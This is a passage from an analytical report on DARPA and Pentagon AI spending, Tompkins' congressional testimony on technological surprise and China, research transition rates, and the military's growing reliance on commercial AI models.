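DARPA's AI spending has become harder to follow since Tompkins left. In its FY2026 request, the agency moved projects worth roughly $1.4 billion from its Network-Centric Warfare program to a new budget line, according to Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026). Anyone comparing individual budget lines with those of earlier years has to account for the move.

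Sources differ even on the size of DARPA's overall budget. GovCIO Media's *DARPA Chief Outlines Unmanned Military Tech Advancements* reports that Stephen Winchell, the current director, oversees more than 280 programs and a budget of nearly $5 billion. Zoldi's *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* reports that in May 2026 Winchell described a portfolio of roughly $4 billion a year. He may have left out overhead or some classified work, but the account doesn't explain the difference.

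Winchell told the same audience that the 2018 investment of $2 billion had launched 130 AI programs. The money was also for existing programs, so "launched" probably overstates it. He said DARPA was working on what commercial AI could not or would not do, and was not trying to compete with the companies building the most advanced models. His examples of this work included thousand-fold gains in speed, large cuts in power use, and mathematical methods for verifying how models behave. He had also just approved a program on security and consensus among multiple AI agents. Zoldi's account gives no dollar figures for any of this work.

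In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who now oversees DARPA, said that he had cut the Pentagon's list of critical technologies from 14 to six. The new list includes applied AI but not microelectronics, which was DARPA's largest area under Tompkins. Michael said microelectronics remained important.

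The largest new requests for AI are outside DARPA. The Pentagon asked for $4.2 billion for FY2027 to build its own AI infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. DARPA's entire FY2023 request was about the same size. Senator Joni Ernst said in a hearing that funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, would rise from $225 million to $55 billion, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Counting those drones as AI would change the total by more than 170 times DARPA's last AI request under Tompkins.

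## China, technological surprise and getting research into use

At neither hearing did Tompkins argue that DARPA's AI programs in particular would keep the United States ahead of China. She defended the agency's work as a whole with an argument about technological surprise. She never set the argument out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Rivals can develop technologies that the United States does not expect and cannot quickly counter.
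2. The best protection is to create such surprises first.
3. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so creating surprises takes many risky bets.
4. Some of the bets must fail, because an agency whose programs all succeed is choosing ones that are too safe.

In her second year, Tompkins put more weight on creating surprises. Her 2021 statement in the Senate Appropriations Committee record referred to fomenting surprise "when necessary". She dropped that qualification in 2022, making this the normal method rather than an occasional one.

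Rivals can produce surprises. In the transcript of her second hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Support and Fostering Innovation* (2022), Tompkins described a missile test as a step toward "reclaiming U.S. leadership in hypersonic weapons", which implies that the United States had lost its lead.

The claim that creating surprises is the best protection is weaker, because an American hypersonic missile does not stop a Chinese one. Creating surprises can still help indirectly, because engineers who have built a weapon know better how to detect and counter it, and an enemy who can't predict what American forces will do has to plan for more possibilities. But some protection comes from defensive work, which DARPA also did. Its Glide Breaker program, for example, worked on stopping hypersonic weapons.

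Rivals can also copy American technology. When Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked about this in 2021, Barbara McQuiston, the Pentagon's acting research chief, replied that others would always be catching up, but that constantly moving ahead made it harder for them. This approach works only if the United States develops new technology faster than rivals can copy it.

The case for funding many risky programs rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose each program has a 5% chance of changing warfare, and the programs succeed or fail independently. Ten programs give a 40% chance of at least one success. Fifty, about as many as DARPA started each year, give a 92% chance. An agency can therefore produce major successes fairly reliably even if nearly everything it funds falls short. But failures are weak evidence that an agency is ambitious, because badly run programs fail too.

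A Chinese planner would find this argument equally persuasive. If both governments act on it, each technological surprise by one will give the other a reason to pursue more of its own, and Tompkins did not say what would stop the cycle.

### Who named China

Neither of Tompkins' written statements contains the word "China" or "Chinese". In 2021 she wrote of "near-peer adversaries", and in 2022 of "strategic competitors" and "peer adversaries". In both years she blamed the electronics industry's move overseas on "non-market foreign forces", which most senators would probably have taken to mean China. She did not name China aloud at either hearing, even when Senator Mark Kelly asked whether rivals such as Russia and China might exploit genetic data.

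Other officials and senators were much more direct about China than Tompkins was. McQuiston wrote in 2021 that the United States was in a "global arms race" in AI, "most notably with China", which aimed to lead the field by 2030. Jon Tester and Richard Shelby, the subcommittee's two leaders, both opened that year's hearing by describing a contest with China and Russia. Kelly opened the 2022 hearing by saying that China sought to dominate military and commercial technology. Michael Brown, the DIU director, said the Chinese government had stolen plans for American weapons.

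Tompkins named at least one rival country, Russia, in her 2021 statement. It says DARPA researchers gave the FBI information on Russian hacking that contributed to the indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers. That case was already public, which may have made it easier to discuss.

Her silence on China is weak evidence of what she thought. Emil Michael, who now oversees DARPA, submitted a written statement to the House on 14 May 2026 that mentions China only in the name of a committee (Michael (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture*). Five days later he told senators that China was "our main adversary", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Science and Technology Priorities in Review of the Defense Authorization Request* (2026). The wording also depends on the occasion. Heidi Shyu did not name China aloud when she testified beside Tompkins, but two years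 later, for a House hearing about outpacing China, she wrote that it was the only country with both the intent and, increasingly, the capability to reshape the international order (Shyu (2024), in *Outpacing China*).

Outside Congress, Tompkins discussed the dangers of AI in an *On Point* interview with AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics. She said that misuse of AI, "not just by nation-states," could be quite damaging through its effects on society and the economy. She did not say whether the United States was ahead of China. Her biggest worry was that someone had an idea that could change the world and DARPA didn't know about them. That worry is about American leadership, but it concerns talent the agency might overlook at home rather than what rivals might do.

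### Inventing technology or buying it

In 2021, Senator Richard Durbin asked why the United States should struggle to stay ahead of its rivals when it spends far more on its military than they do. He compared the situation to a high school team regularly beating the New York Yankees. McQuiston replied that the armed services sometimes had the burden of running older systems while new technologies arrived. If that was the main problem, the military had more trouble adopting new ideas than coming up with them.

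Brown made that case in 2022, saying that 11 of the 14 technologies the Pentagon considered critical were commercial. Companies updated their products every 12 to 18 months, while the Pentagon's budget process took two or three years, so a product could be out of date before the money to buy it arrived. Because rivals could buy the same products as soon as the United States could, the advantage would go to whichever military put them into use first.

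He wanted Congress to fund lasting needs, such as small drones or satellite imagery, rather than particular products, so that the Pentagon could keep switching to the best product available. He also wanted the Pentagon to stop writing detailed specifications for things that companies already sold. His best example was a radar satellite that can take images through clouds and at night. DIU had tested this commercial technology, and the satellite's images of Russian forces around Ukraine could go straight to the public without exposing classified sources.

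Brown argued that commercial technology was "a way to achieve surprise rapidly", but he promised only "at least technological parity" from buying it quickly. That is about right, because a product that everyone can buy may give the fastest buyer a temporary advantage, but probably not a lasting one.

Tompkins' case is strongest where there is no product to buy. Airlines would not have developed stealth aircraft, and few investors will wait the one or two decades that she said DARPA's biggest successes often took. Some of the products Brown wanted to buy also depend on earlier public research. Commercial drones, for instance, use small GPS receivers, which DARPA helped develop.

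The two approaches work best together, and neither witness presented them as rivals. Tompkins recalled adapting commercial technology within a year for soldiers with brain injuries. Brown said that she was "inventing the future" while his office, DIU, brought in what companies already had. DARPA also helped its researchers start companies, giving each team an average of $250,000 to hire an experienced executive for one or two years. Brown said DIU would look to the successful companies as suppliers. Shyu later explained that most DARPA programs may not lead directly to military use, but a company can develop the technology for private customers until it is ready for DIU to bring back to the military.

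By January 2024, the teams in this program had raised $675 million in private investment, up from $275 million in Tompkins' 2022 statement. Both statements put the number of teams at "more than 50", although DARPA had set a goal in 2021 of helping 150 technologies out of the lab. The investment figures don't show whether soldiers were using the companies' products.

### The valley of death

Many working prototypes never become funded military programs. Officials call this gap the valley of death, and in 2024 Shyu divided it into three gaps: from laboratory to prototype, from prototype to product, and from product to large-scale production. DARPA's start-up program mainly addresses the first. Brown complained mostly about what happens after a prototype works. He said 25% to 30% of DIU's projects had trouble getting the right money at the right time.

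Production can be just as hard for a small company. Shyu told senators in 2022 that a firm that had delivered a few prototypes could not make 1,000 the next day, and that such firms "die on the vine" because they have to wait two or three years for the budget. One remedy, a fund called APFIT, pays small and non-traditional suppliers to begin production. The maker of an uncrewed reconnaissance boat used $14.2 million from the fund to go from one manual production line to eight automated ones, and sped up delivery by two years. The fund had awarded more than $1 billion by May 2026, according to Michael.

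Kelly asked the 2022 witnesses how often technologies failed to reach the troops. Tompkins recalled that about 23% of the work DARPA tracked "simply did not go anywhere". Brown reported 43 transitions, a transition rate of 45%.

| Organization | Reported figure | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 2022 | 23% went nowhere | Work that made no progress along any of about eight routes |
| DIU, 2022 | 45% transitioned | Projects with a working prototype, a production contract and a budget |
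| DIU, 2021 | 10% transitioned | Apparently companies under contract (19 transitions, 189 companies) |
| Other Pentagon prototyping programs, 2021 | about 80% transitioned | Capabilities passed to military users |

Subtracting DARPA's 23% from 100% leaves 77%, but this does not show that DARPA did much better than DIU. Tompkins said only that the rest was "moving", which included work still maturing in another government laboratory, and that she did not know what percentage had directly reached the troops. Brown counted a project only once the military had a contract and money to buy the result. DIU also started with products that companies already sold and aimed to field them within one or two years, while DARPA started with ideas that might not work.

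The denominators probably differ too. If 43 transitions were 45% of the total, the total was about 96 projects. But those 43 and the 75 projects DIU had underway add up to 118, so Brown was probably leaving out unfinished work. DIU's transitions roughly doubled in a year, but its reported rate more than quadrupled, most likely because McQuiston was counting companies and Brown was counting completed projects.

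DARPA's 23% is also surprisingly low for an agency that is supposed to take big risks. Tompkins wrote in both statements that no other Pentagon agency took on projects with such a high possibility of failure. Yet McQuiston's prototyping programs, which work with much more mature technology, failed about 20% of the time. DARPA may have taken less risk than Tompkins suggested, but it is more likely that programs could easily count as "moving", given how many routes counted.

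Shyu gave a good reason why nobody has better numbers. A technology may pass to a subcontractor two, three or four levels down, which builds it into a part for a larger company that sells the finished system to the military. The Pentagon has no contractual way to track this. Shyu described one case that she knew about only because she had been involved. A DARPA contract of about $1.5 million for packaging microwave electronics inspired a new radar design at Raytheon, and about a decade later the design helped the company win a contract for the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter.

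Her story shows that DARPA's records can miss real successes, but it doesn't show how often. People remember the small contract that led to a radar and forget the ones that produced nothing useful. Raytheon also spent its own money on the design, so it is unclear how much credit DARPA deserves. None of the witnesses gave a separate transition rate for AI.

### Where military AI comes from now

Companies now build the most capable AI models that the US military uses. Senator Elissa Slotkin said in May 2026 that the private sector, rather than government-funded laboratories, was leading this change in warfare. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, agreed, writing in *Science and Technology Posture Hearing* (2026) that the department must "leverage – not compete with – commercial innovation". He put private spending on AI infrastructure at more than $400 billion in 2025.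 That is over 1,000 times DARPA's last AI request under Tompkins.

The Pentagon's main platform for general-purpose AI, GenAI.mil, runs on models from these companies. Michael reported more than 1.4 million users and 65 million prompts in its first five months. That averages about nine prompts per user per month, so use is very broad but not very deep. His best example was an Army corps that used the platform to write a 2,000-page operations order for an exercise. Nine writers finished it in six weeks instead of the usual six to nine months.

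The armed services are also relying more on companies for autonomy. An Army official told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026 that the service was accepting risk in its own autonomy research because it expected to use commercial work. Brown recommended something similar, though he was talking about buying products rather than cutting research.

Government still contributes a lot to turning AI into something soldiers can use. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. Stanley wrote that good image recognition was not enough, and that the breakthrough came from putting engineers beside military users and building tools around their decisions. He credited the resulting system, along with a shared data platform, with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 operation against Iran. His account is evidence of speed and scale, but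 not of accuracy, because he gave no figures for mistaken targets.

DARPA's role is now more specialized. Michael still called it an engine of "technological surprise", but his examples were medical triage, heavy-lift drones, and autonomous vehicles working alongside Army units. He did not credit DARPA with any of the models on GenAI.mil.

Buying AI also means accepting a supplier's terms. In May 2026, Slotkin and Senator Gary Peters criticized the Pentagon for declaring Anthropic, a leading AI company, a supply chain risk. Michael replied that Anthropic's contract prohibited uses such as weapons development and battlefield management, and that the company could shut the system off if it disliked how the military was using it. He said seven other suppliers had agreed to all lawful uses. A military that owned its model would avoid such disputes. Stanley's plans include computing centers that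 could train very large models on classified data, so the Pentagon has not entirely ruled out building its own.

Pentagon leaders now describe the contest with China mainly as a race over these commercial models. Michael put the American lead at six to 12 months and said it had recently grown by a few months. He accused China of using American models to make cheap copies without the safeguards. Stanley estimated that the Chinese state had invested $150 billion to $300 billion in energy and computing for AI over recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. That comparison makes the United States look further behind than it is, because American companies spent more than $300 billion in 2025 alone.

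The size of the lead strengthens Brown's case. If the Pentagon needs two or three years to budget for a new system and China can field one within a year, American forces could be using older AI than Chinese forces even though American companies are ahead. Stanley said his office had cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days, but faster contracting helps only if the money is already available.

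Slotkin compared the AI race to the nuclear arms race but drew a different lesson from it than Tompkins' argument would suggest. She said the United States had negotiated arms control without trusting the Soviet Union, and that she was glad Donald Trump and Xi Jinping seemed to have discussed guardrails on AI.
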